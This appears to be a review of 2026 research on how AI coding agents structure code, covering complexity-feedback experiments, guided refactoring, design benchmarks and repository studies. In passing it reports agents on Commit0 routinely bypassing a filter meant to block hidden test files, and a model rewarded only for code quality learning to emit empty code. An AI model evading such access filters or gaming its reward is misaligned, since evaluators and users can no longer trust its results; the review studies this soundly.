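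## Experiments that feed complexity measures to agents

In Kadam's experiment, linter findings hardly changed the complexity of the functions. Complexity falls sharply when agents receive measurements of it as they work, but more because they split functions than because they simplify them.

Chapados and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. After each turn in which an agent changed code, they sent the agent a list of the changed functions whose cyclomatic complexity exceeded 6. This is much like enabling Ruff's complexity rule, C901, with a limit of 6, so the experiment tests what a project gains by adding a structural rule to the tool loop. They measured structure and correctness but report no results from an ordinary linter.

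### Five versions of the same loop

A structure score might improve because the agent received measurements, or only because it kept receiving advice to write clean code. To separate these explanations, Chapados and colleagues compared five conditions:

| Condition | Message after each turn that changes code |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder | General advice on readable and testable code |
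| Complexity | The same advice, plus the changed functions with complexity above 6 |
| Coverage | The same advice, plus the changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests do not run |
| Both | The same advice and both lists |

The advice was for the agent to reread each function it had changed, simplify nested conditions, move separate responsibilities into named helpers, merge repeated branches and test the result. The complexity list added specifics, such as the function `attrib` in one run, which had a complexity of 18 against the limit of 6.

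Four models worked under all five conditions: two proprietary ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and two with openly available weights, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They did so on three Python benchmarks, each with tests that the agents were not allowed to see:

- In Commit0, an agent rebuilds a Python library from its specification. The experiment used 25 libraries.
- In SlopCodeBench, an agent extends its own program over three to eight stages. The conversation starts afresh at each stage, but the code stays. The experiment used 35 problems.
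- In SWE-EVO, an agent updates a published project to its next release. The experiment used 35 updates from six projects.

The main measure of structure was erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. The messages used a cyclomatic complexity limit of 6, so an agent that follows them will also lower its erosion score.

### How far erosion fell

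The table shows erosion with the reminder alone, and how much it changed when the agents also got the complexity list.

| Model | SlopCodeBench, reminder | Change with complexity list | Commit0, reminder | Change with complexity list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | 0.251 | −0.123 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | 0.231 | −0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | 0.122 | −0.070 |
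| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | 0.311 | −0.266 |

On SlopCodeBench, the complexity list removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder. On Commit0, it removed about half for three models and more than four fifths for Luna. The agents were clearly acting on the list, since 94% to 97% of the functions it flagged on SlopCodeBench were within the limit by the end of the run. With the reminder alone, only 4% to 18% of the over-limit functions that the agents edited ended up within the limit.

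The effect was much smaller on SWE-EVO, where the agents edited large existing projects. The starting code had an average erosion of 0.330, and the complexity list lowered the final erosion by 0.003 to 0.011, depending on the model. Only the results for DeepSeek and Luna were statistically significant. A small change is expected because the list covered only functions the agent had just edited, and most of the final code existed before the agent started.

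Feedback about test coverage did not improve structure. On SlopCodeBench, it raised erosion by 0.067 for DeepSeek, 0.056 for GLM and 0.108 for Luna, compared with the reminder. The erosion score excludes test code, so the increase was in the programs themselves. The experiment does not show why this happened, but the agents may have put more effort into tests and less into following the advice about structure. However, all four models improved the coverage of poorly tested functions on SlopCodeBench more often with the coverage list than without it.

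### Undoing the splits

To find out how much of the improvement came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues put the pieces back together on paper. The procedure, called inlining, works as follows:

1. Take the final programs from two runs of the same task by the same model, one with the reminder alone and one with the complexity list. Calculate the difference in erosion between them.
2. In both programs, find every function that is called from only one place.
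3. Measure the code again as if each of those functions were written inside its caller.
4. Calculate the difference in erosion again, and compare it with the first figure.

If an agent only splits a function, as in the earlier `checkout` example, all of the improvement disappears when the pieces are inlined. Some of it may remain if the agent instead replaces several of the conditions with a lookup table, because inlining cannot bring those conditions back.

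The next table compares the complexity list with the reminder. Its last column gives the change in the program's total number of decision points, which splitting a function does not reduce.

| Benchmark and model | Change in erosion | Change after inlining | Share that survives | Change in decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | 10% | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | 14% | −16% |
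| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | 67% | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | 9% | −14% |
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | 17% | +1% |
| Commit0, GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 23% | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | 17% | +4% |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | 28% | −16% |

Including the runs that received both lists, the share that remains is 8% to 18% on SlopCodeBench for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, and 3% to 46% on Commit0 for all four models. Haiku is an exception on SlopCodeBench because it had little erosion left to remove.

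Most of the fall in erosion therefore came from splitting. On SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek, GLM and Luna also simplified their programs, which had 14% to 21% fewer decision points whether the agents received the complexity list alone or both lists. On Commit0, Luna's programs had 16% fewer decision points, but the totals for DeepSeek and GLM changed by no more than about 4%, so their improvement came almost entirely from splitting.

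A program can lose a sixth of its decision points while little of its erosion improvement survives inlining, because erosion is the share of complexity in functions that score above 10. If one function holds nearly all of a program's complexity and an agent simplifies it from 40 to 30, the function still scores above 10 and still holds nearly all of the complexity, so erosion hardly changes. The inlined figure can therefore understate simplification. It also doesn't count good splits as improvements, and most of the splits that Chapados and colleagues reviewed by hand were good.

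Other measures that the agents did not receive are mostly consistent with the SlopCodeBench result. The benchmark's verbosity score, which includes repeated code, improved for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna.

### What the reminder achieved by itself

On SlopCodeBench, the reminder alone lowered erosion for every model, compared with no message at all:

| Model | Effect of the reminder | Further effect of the complexity list |
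|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | −0.692 |

For Haiku, the general advice in the reminder produced almost all of the fall in erosion. The total fall was more than 0.4, and the measurements added only 0.045 to the effect of the advice. Without the reminder condition, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the measurements. For the other three models, the measurements had a larger effect than the advice. On Commit0, the reminder lowered erosion only for Haiku and Luna.

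The control does not separate the effect of the complexity limit from the effect of the measurements. Agents in the complexity condition received a numerical limit together with the names and scores of the functions that exceeded it, and no group received the limit without the measurements. Some of the benefit might therefore come simply from telling an agent to keep every function at 6 or below, which a team could do in its standing instructions without measuring anything.

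In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor each of 60 small Java programs ten times in a row, without saying what to change. Refactoring is reorganising code without changing what it does. Complexity fell sharply after the first request and then levelled off, although the agents kept editing. The programs were fairly clean to begin with, so larger and messier code might keep improving for longer.

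### Whether the simpler code still worked

An agent can also reduce complexity by leaving features out, so lower erosion means little unless the program still works. Kadam's review describes an extreme example from training, in which one team found that a model rewarded only for code quality learned to produce empty code or comments.

Chapados and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of hidden tests that passed, for any model on any benchmark. But the estimates are imprecise, and on each benchmark the results for at least one model are compatible with a loss of 6 percentage points or more.

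The agents that received both lists on SlopCodeBench showed the clearest hint of a lower pass rate. Averaged over the four models, their pass rate was 1.7 points lower than with the reminder, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1. A statistical model fitted to all the test results together gave an odds ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96. If a test had a 75% chance of passing with the reminder, that ratio would put its chance at about 71% with both lists. Counting missing results as zero increases the average loss to 4 points, and the interval then excludes zero.

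With the complexity list alone, the average pass rate on SlopCodeBench was 0.3 points higher than with the reminder (interval −1.2 to +1.8). Missing features are therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall in decision points on that benchmark.

Keeping the tests hidden took some effort. On Commit0, agents routinely bypassed a filter meant to block access to certain files. Chapados and colleagues excluded 36 runs in which an agent had accessed hidden material or finished library code.

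The complexity list is quick to produce because the tool only has to read the files that changed. Coverage takes longer because the tool has to rerun the agent's tests after every turn. On SlopCodeBench, these reruns added 33% to 44% to the time the DeepSeek and GLM models themselves took.

### Refactoring guided by a quality score

The agents in that experiment were writing new features. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) instead gave an agent existing code and asked it only to make the code more maintainable. The code consisted of 24,620 single-file solutions to programming contest problems (9,825 in C++, 9,795 in Java and 5,000 in Python). The agent was gptme, running Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model.

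The agent refactored every file twice, starting from the original each time. In the unguided run, it used its own judgement to find maintainability problems, fixed them, then reread the file and repeated the process if it found more. In the guided run, it used CodeScene, a commercial analysis tool, to find the problems and check the result. CodeScene lists code smells, patterns that often indicate poor design, such as functions with a complexity of 9 or more. It also combines them into a Code Health score from 1 to 10, where 10 is best. The agent had no tests in either run, but Hagatulah and colleagues tested every program afterwards.

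| Language | Code Health rose, unguided → guided | Passed all tests, unguided → guided | Both, unguided → guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 30.6% → 69.6% | 62.1% → 59.8% | 17.6% → 42.8% |
| Java | 46.9% → 81.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 33.6% → 54.8% |
| Python | 43.0% → 77.2% | 82.4% → 78.7% | 34.4% → 60.3% |

With guidance, the share of files that both scored better and still worked rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, but somewhat more programs broke. Some of these failures were not caused by the agent's code. In C++, the connection to CodeScene failed in 575 guided runs before the agent had finished refactoring, which may explain the whole drop in working programs for that language. An agent that could run tests would probably have caught some of the other faults. Guided runs used three to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as unguided runs.

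The Code Health result is circular, because the agent was working to raise the score that Hagatulah and colleagues then used to judge it. They therefore also ran RefactoringMiner, a tool that compares two versions of a program and identifies the kinds of edit between them without using Code Health. Without guidance, the agent mostly renamed things. In Java, guidance cut variable renames from about 71,000 to 12,000 and raised the number of times the agent moved part of a function into a new one from about 11,000 to 35,000. In Python, these extractions more than doubled. RefactoringMiner could not analyse the C++ files.

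This confirms that guidance changed how the agent worked, and that the higher scores did not come from cosmetic edits alone. But inlining reverses function extraction, and RefactoringMiner does not show whether the agent removed any decision points. Hagatulah and colleagues did not repeat their measurements with the new functions inlined.

The unguided run partly matches the reminder control, since its instructions also told the agent to look for problems and check again. But the two sets of instructions differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the measurements from that of the wording. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool.

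### New coupling between the pieces

Splitting functions produced more functions with over four arguments, which CodeScene reports as a smell. The Java files had 1,080 such findings at the start, 2,823 after unguided refactoring and 4,825 after guided refactoring. When an agent moves part of a function into a new one, it has to pass in values that the code could previously access directly. This agent tended to pass them as separate arguments instead of grouping related values into an object. With guidance, the findings increased less in the other two languages, by 66% in C++ and 58% in Python.

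Duplication findings in C++ also rose from 2,253 to 3,614 with guidance, but hardly rose without it. In Python, duplication rose in both cases, but less with guidance.

CodeScene reports all these smells, so the agent could see them. It was told to continue until no new problems remained, but it sometimes decided that a finding was not worth fixing. In one Java session, the agent tried three times to clear a finding about nested conditions in a search function, then stopped because it concluded that the algorithm naturally had two parts, which may have been sensible. The extra arguments are harder to defend because the agent's own edits had introduced them.

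Jiang and colleagues saw something similar in agents that were given no measurements. As the agents continued to refactor, the average number of other classes that each class depended on kept rising after complexity had levelled off. Splitting code seems to increase coupling whether or not a tool encourages it, and guidance leads agents to split more.

### Code that is already in poor shape

Guidance worked best on code that was already fairly healthy. Hagatulah and colleagues estimated break-even Code Health scores of 4.9 for C++, 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. Below these scores, the guided agent was less likely than the unguided one to produce a file that both scored better and passed its tests. It still raised the score, but it broke the program more often because it attempted deeper changes to code that was harder to restructure. The exact thresholds are uncertain because few files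 scored so low, with only ten Python files below 6, and they may differ for stronger models.

Two smaller studies tested stronger models on real projects. In *REFINE*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) gave 450 files from 15 open-source systems, along with findings from the Java checker PMD, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. PMD findings fell by 68% to 73%. Total cyclomatic complexity fell by 1% for GPT-5.5, 7% for Opus and 21% for Gemini, but only Gemini's reduction was statistically significant. Average function length did not improve significantly for any model. Gemini's reduction may not all come from simplification, since it deleted the most code and failed to preserve the public functions of 62 files. Waseem and colleagues did not compile the resulting code or run tests on it.

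In the other study, *Software Engineering LLMs*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol a large budget to improve five open-source projects of about 2,700 to 33,000 lines. CodeScene guided the agent, which kept a change only if the project's tests passed and its Code Health score rose. After nearly 99 hours and $1,500, the agent had kept 93 changes. Four projects gained between 0.10 and 0.50 points on the 10-point Code Health scale. The fifth, Dateutil, rose from 3.88 to 5.64, still below the others' starting scores. Three of the five runs used up their budgets before the agent ran out of improvements to make.

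Ebrahimi and colleagues contrast this with an industrial report of a 300,000-line codebase whose score rose from 5.6 to a perfect 10 in three weeks, for about $4,000 in model costs. That project had its own refactoring guide, which its developers kept improving, and specialised checks that the program still behaved correctly. Neither effort included a comparison run without CodeScene, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the measurements.

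## Benchmarks that check structure without telling the agent

Coding agents often write working code that breaks a project's intended design when nobody has told them what the design is. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure this by scoring code with structural checks that the agents cannot see. These benchmarks are good evidence of how agents organise code without instructions about structure, but weaker evidence about linters, because none of them recorded whether the finished code passed one.

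### Needle in the Repo

For *Needle in the Repo* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change for a model to make. Every change has at least two plausible solutions, including one that fits the project's design and a shortcut that works equally well for now. The model receives the project and an ordinary request that does not mention design. A program then builds the result, runs hidden tests of its behaviour, and runs hidden structural checks written for that task.

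The tasks cover nine aspects of maintainability, such as reusing existing code, keeping responsibilities separate and avoiding unnecessary dependencies. Ten tasks involve a single change, and the other 11 involve a series of changes in which the model has to build on its own earlier code.

Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a model combined with a way of running it. Each configuration attempted every task once, which gave 483 runs:

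| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structural checks | 175 | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the structural checks | 64 | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests only | 152 | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 50 | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 42 | 8.7% |

In total, 239 runs passed the tests, and 64 of those (27%) failed the structural checks. The paper's table of results by task lists only 32 such runs, which would make the share 15%. The higher figure is more credible because it fits the totals for the other outcomes and because the descriptions of three tasks alone account for 48 such runs.

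### The "add" example

In one of those three tasks, the model has to write a function called `add`, first for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. By the end, 17 of the 23 configurations had written a separate copy for each type:

```cpp
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
// and the same again for float and long long
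```

C++ also allows a single definition, called a template, that works for every type:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions pass all the tests. The structural check looks for a general definition such as the template and allows at most one definition written for a specific type, so the copies fail. A complexity limit would not catch them, since each copy has a complexity of 1.

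The copies become a problem if the project later needs another number type, because someone would have to add a fifth copy, whereas the template would need no change. But the task named only four types, and each copy is one line long. The copies also prevent some unintended uses, such as passing in two pieces of text, which the template would accept and join together. A reviewer could reasonably approve either version. Excluding this task lowers the share of test-passing runs that failed the structural checks from 27% to 22%.

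### Whether text matching penalises good designs

Some of the structural checks search the code for particular pieces of text, so they could penalise a legitimate design that happens to contain them. This might happen in another task, where the model has to let users type a search filter on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The project already has code that reads and validates filters. The intended solution splits up the line and passes the parts to that code, while the shortcut is to write a second parser with its own number handling and error messages.

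One part of the hidden check fails any solution that contains `std::stoi` or `std::isdigit`, standard functions for converting text to a number and recognising a digit. Another part searches for a function named `ParseInlineFilter` together with field names and error messages that belong in the validation code.

These conditions can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model might use `std::isdigit` harmlessly, for example to find where a value ends, and still pass everything to the existing code. Neither condition would catch a second parser that had a different name and converted numbers with another standard function.

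Zhu and colleagues reply that each check applies to one small project, where they know in advance which code belongs where. They also ran every check on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it distinguished them. This should remove the obvious errors, but the team wrote those sample solutions itself and does not report whether independent programmers agreed with the checks' results on the models' code.

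False alarms in the filter task cannot have affected the total much. Four other tasks account for 54 of the 64 runs, so at most ten came from the remaining 17 tasks, including this one. It matters more whether the checks in those four tasks are fair. The "add" check is debatable. The check in a task about passing data between two modules is easier to defend, because 15 configurations put validation or other processing in the function that hands the data over when it belonged in the receiving module. The 27% shows that tests miss real design faults, but it rests on too few tasks to be a good estimate of how often agents make them.

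### What agent mode changed

In 11 of the configurations, the model ran inside a coding agent that could look through the project's files. These configurations solved 45.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 28.2% for the 12 that called a model directly. Eight of the nine models tested both ways did better as agents. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 each went from 6 solved tasks to 12, the highest score in the study.

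The agents still struggled with changes that built on earlier ones, solving 28% of those tasks compared with 64% of the single-change tasks. Dependency control was the hardest of the nine aspects, with 2 successes in 46 attempts (4.3%), both by agents.

At most 10 of the 44 failures were working code with bad dependencies. The rest failed their tests or did not build. According to Zhu and colleagues, models often began the right redesign in these tasks but did not carry it through the whole project. The agents could not run a compiler, which would have reported many of the places they had missed.

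Senior SWE-Bench, a later benchmark, also scores design separately from behaviour, and the two scores rank models differently. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also takes into account a judge's view of the code and the design preferences for each task. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of four models, 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate, 46.5%, but a higher tasteful rate, 29.1%.

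### SlopCodeBench and verbosity

The checks in Needle in the Repo depend on someone deciding what the right design is. In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues leave the design to the agent and measure general properties of the resulting code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. Each specification describes only the program's required external behavior.

In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching code. The first stage covers only Python files and simple text searches. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and then Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes Python-specific code throughout the program in the first stage, it has a lot to rewrite later.

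Besides erosion, the share of complexity that lies in functions above 10, Orlanski and colleagues measure verbosity:

```text
verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code
            ÷ all lines of code
```

A line that both matches a pattern and is duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a pattern and 40 duplicated lines, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200, or 0.40.

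The paper's version has 137 patterns, drawn from agents' habits, established good practice and complaints on social media. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, gives examples. One is a loop that counts through the positions in a list when it could go through the items directly. Another is `a < b and b < c`, which Python can express as `a < b < c`. Pylint has rules for both, so this part of the measure overlaps with ordinary linting.

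### How the code changed from stage to stage

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.5. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is expected, because the programs became larger. But the average complexity of the worst function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

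They then measured 473 open-source Python projects in the same way. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose on average. However, the agents' standard instructions said that satisfying the specification was all they needed to do. Three models also worked with a second prompt, which asked for clean code and warned against very large functions, heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and similar faults. The results were very different:

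| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All 15 models, standard prompt | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, standard prompt | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, quality prompt | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, quality prompt | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, standard prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, quality prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 |

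With the quality prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced less eroded code than the average open-source project. The twofold difference therefore applies to agents told to focus only on the specification, and many developers give better instructions.

With the quality prompt, code started out better but mostly got worse at about the same rate as without it. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better code than it started with. Averaged over the three models, the share of stages that passed every test, including those from earlier stages, was 2.4 percentage points lower with the quality prompt and 3.6 points lower with another prompt that told the agent to plan first.

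Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast in agents' code as in the open-source projects. This comparison is less reliable than the one between average levels, because growth was measured per step and the steps may involve very different amounts of work. An agent's step was a whole set of new requirements, while a project's step was the gap between two commits (saved changes) from a sample of up to 30 in its history.

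The decline can also be avoided. When Chapados and colleagues sent agents lists of overly complex functions, erosion on these problems stayed at or below 0.022 at every stage.

### Newer models on SlopCodeBench

Newer models write less verbose code, but they still put much of its complexity in large functions. The table shows selected results from Snorkel AI. Effort sets how much reasoning the model does.

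| Model | Effort | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
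| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

At extra high effort, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was below the open-source average of 0.19. No model in the table came close to the open-source average of 0.34 for erosion. More effort reduced Opus 5.5's erosion considerably, but it cost about four times as much per stage and slightly fewer stages passed every test. The leaderboard does not show which prompt each run used, and some older rows come from runs with the quality prompt, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

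Erosion also measures only one aspect of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) had agents repeatedly change programs built on two different architectures, and the erosion scores pointed in the opposite direction from the study's main structural comparison. In SlopCodeBench itself, a program's line count predicted the cost of the next stage much better than erosion did (correlations of 0.50 and 0.17).

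### What happens when agents are told the architecture

If hidden rules are the problem, the obvious remedy is to state them. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested how stating the rules affects the program's behaviour. Agents had to build the server for a blogging site from a fixed specification, with 19 operations such as posting an article or following a user. The same 291 automatic checks of behaviour, called assertions, applied to every version.

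The researchers then varied the requirements for how the agent should build the server. There were three kinds:

- The architecture requirement called for four layers, each in its own folder: one for handling requests, one for the main logic, one for data access and one for data definitions. Code in a lower layer could not import from a higher one.
- The database requirement specified either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
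- The last requirement specified a library for working with the database, SQLAlchemy in Python or Sequelize in JavaScript.

Combining these requirements with eight web frameworks produced 80 tasks, some with no extra requirements and others with up to all three. Separate programs checked whether the agents met the requirements, and a run that missed any of them scored zero.

Eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of the assertions when there were no extra requirements. Their average fell from 78% to 49% when all three applied, a loss of about 30 percentage points. The researchers call this constraint decay. To separate the causes, they compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement:

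| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed |
|---|---|
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 points |
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points |
| SQLite | −14.3 points |
| SQLAlchemy | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize | −0.6 points |

Most of the loss therefore came from requiring a database, which adds functionality as much as structure. Without that requirement, an agent could keep all the data in memory. The relevant figure for code organisation is the loss of about 9 points from the layered architecture.

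The agents almost always followed the rules they were given. Removing the penalty for broken rules reduced the average loss only from 30 points to 28. This is nearly the reverse of the "add" example, where most models passed the tests but missed the unstated design. When agents know the required structure, they tend to produce it, but their programs are more likely to have faults.

The compliance checks were fairly lenient. A program passed the architecture check if it had at least three of the four layers in separate folders and no import in the wrong direction. An agent could meet both conditions and still put the main logic in the wrong layer. The database library check required only evidence that the program used the library, so a program could import SQLAlchemy and then bypass it.

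Dente and colleagues also removed features from existing layered projects and asked agents to restore them. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 55% of the tasks. The researchers checked only behaviour in these tasks, although the tasks would also have been a good test of whether agents follow a design they can see in the code. The main experiment used models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so the losses may be a different size with current models.

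### Structural problems in larger systems

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, looked for structural problems in complete applications. They used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents take roles such as architect and engineer, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. MetaGPT built four versions of each of five applications, including a game and an online bookshop, from increasingly detailed requirements. The researchers then counted code smells with the analysis tool PyExamine.

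The prompts told the agents to divide the code into modules, and they created many files. But related behaviour was often scattered among those files, and large "manager" classes held much of the logic. The researchers call this a "modular mirage". Checks that only count files or folders can miss it.

The paper's headline result is weaker. The number of architectural smells was strongly correlated with the number of lines of code (a rank correlation of 0.94), which the paper presents as a law that quality declines as volume grows. But the correlation uses total smells rather than smells per line, and a longer program would tend to have more smells even if its quality were the same. The sample is also only 20 programs from one system and one model.

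In 2025, Santa Molison and colleagues reported that language models wrote more maintainable code than people, based on issues found by SonarQube. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby object that such totals mix superficial findings, such as missing documentation, with structural ones. In their own test on 90 programming contest problems, Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote 11 overly long functions, compared with one in a set of human solutions, but the human solutions had four cases of poorly organised shared data, a smell that never appeared in the models' code.

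### Whether anyone ran a linter

None of the four main studies reports a linter result for the finished code:

| Study | Did the agents know the structural rules? | Could they run a linter? | Did they run one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Needle in the Repo* | No | No, they could only read files | No |
| SlopCodeBench | No, though some prompts gave general advice | Yes, they had a command line | Not recorded |
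| *Constraint decay* | Yes, when building from scratch | Yes, they had a command line | Not recorded |
| *AI-Generated Smells* | Only a general request for modules | Not reported | Not reported |

Any SlopCodeBench program with erosion above zero would break Ruff's complexity rule, C901, with the limit set to 10. But Ruff's old default rules didn't include C901, so code with an average erosion of 0.68 could still have passed them, though whether it did is unknown.

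The separate parts of the verbosity score come closest to measuring lint findings and structure in the same code. Over the course of a run, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of matches to the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. A team that watched only a pattern-based report would have seen almost no change. This is evidence that the two measures can move separately, but it doesn't show that badly structured code had a clean report, because the programs contained matches throughout.

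## What agent-written code looks like in real repositories

In public repositories, code written with AI tools is about as complex as comparable human code, but projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor became more complex overall, mostly because they grew. These findings come from observational studies, which measure existing code without controlling who wrote it or why. People have usually reviewed this code and sometimes edited it, unlike the benchmark programs, which nobody corrected between stages.

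### Complexity, nesting and duplication

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) with 4,027 from people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. For 8,933 of them, in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, a program measured how deeply the added lines were nested and how often they contained branching keywords.

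Authorship explained only about 1% of the variation in either measure. Claude Code's additions had a median nesting depth of four levels, compared with three for every other group, including people. But its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people. Size may explain the difference, because a large change has more chances to contain a deeply nested line. Codex added slightly fewer overlong lines and "to do" comments than people did.

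These are rough measures, and Kraishan did not examine duplication or the dependencies between modules. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) covered both in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. For comparison, they looked for human code of similar length in the same language, from the same repository before its first known use of AI. This gave them 7,471 AI-labelled files and 36,855 smaller units, mostly functions, with human matches.

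Many of the differences in complexity and nesting were statistically significant, as is likely in such a large sample, but they were tiny. Class design was similar too. In Python, human-written classes depended on slightly more classes than agent-written ones did, but no difference in class design exceeded 0.14 standard deviations. In Java, no difference in class design was significant.

Duplication was lower in the AI-labelled code, at 14.3% of lines against 27.6% in the human code. Nearly all of the gap came from repetition between files. The human sample had up to two matches for each AI file, which gave more opportunity for repeats, but the human rate was still higher when Mao and colleagues kept only one match per AI file. Their concern about sample size suggests that they searched for repeats within each sample. If so, they would have missed AI code that repeats a function people had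 already written elsewhere in the project, as in the online shop example.

Most of this code came from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the results apply only indirectly to agents. Mao and colleagues suggest that one reason for the small differences may be that programmers revised the code before committing it. Such revision could partly explain the contrast with SlopCodeBench, where agents working alone produced code about twice as eroded as the code in open-source projects.

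### Later rewriting and reverts

The agents differed more in what happened after a project accepted their code. Kraishan looked for reverts, which are commits that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Reverted | Odds relative to people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 1 |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
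| Cursor | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |

Only the results for Codex and Devin differ significantly from the human rate, and both should be treated with caution. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to each pull request's most-changed file, so some of the reverts counted may have undone other work. Also, only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, and some projects may revert changes more readily than others.

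Files changed by agents did not receive many more later commits than files changed by people. Copilot's received fewer, and the other agents' were close to the human level. The difference between Claude Code and people was negligible unless the count was divided by the size of the change. That gave Claude Code a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people, but the calculation favours large changes.

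Mao and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Commits with AI-labelled code had similar follow-up to human commits in the first week, but more edits by more people after 30 and 90 days, and the files took longer to settle. The extra work was concentrated in a minority of commits. Neither study shows why people returned to the code. They may have been repairing poor structure or adding features to a part of the program that was in demand.

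Results on defects slightly favour agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, though most of the differences were not significant. Kraishan found possible security problems in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's.

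### Projects that adopted Cursor

Changes that look ordinary one at a time can still make a project harder to understand as they accumulate. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file.

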